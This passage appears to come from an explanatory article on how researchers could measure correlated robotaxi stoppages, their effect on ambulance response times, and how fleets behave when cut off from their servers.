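To estimate the correlation, researchers would first need the time, place and length of every stop, and the number of cars in service at the time. They could then rearrange the formula, dividing the observed variance of the hourly counts by Np(1 − p), subtracting 1, and dividing by N − 1. A fleet of 4,000 cars with a mean of four stopped at a time and a standard deviation of 13 would have a correlation of about 0.01. Robotaxi companies now have to report the times and places to California's DMV, but researchers would need access to that data and to the lengths of stops that Waymo has kept confidential.

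An estimate based on a year without an outage could be badly misleading, though. Suppose the total outage in the second row of the table came as one 53-minute failure every ten years instead of five minutes every year. Someone who watched the fleet for one year would have about a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, and would then conclude that the cars failed independently. Records of near misses, such as a ten-second server failure or a surge in calls for remote help that staff barely managed to answer, would give an earlier warning.

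To find out how harm rises with the number of stopped robotaxis, researchers would also need the arrival times of ambulances and fire engines, matched with the positions of the stopped cars. They could compare journeys past one stopped car with journeys past five or twenty, on similar streets and at similar hours. If 20 cars together delayed ambulances by about 20 times as much in total as one car did, the harm would be proportional and the average would be a good enough guide. A total delay nearer 400 times as long would support the square rule. Researchers would have to adjust either result for other traffic, because human drivers also delay ambulances during a blackout. Hospitals would have to supply patient outcomes, because a four-minute delay can matter far more for a cardiac arrest than for a broken wrist.

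Large stoppages will hopefully be too rare for researchers to collect many examples. A company could instead disconnect some of its cars from the servers on a closed site, count how many park safely, and use a traffic simulation to estimate how the rest would affect traffic on a real street map. These tests would cover only the scenarios that the engineers chose, but an afternoon of them could provide more evidence about how cars respond to losing the servers than another 100 million miles with the servers running.
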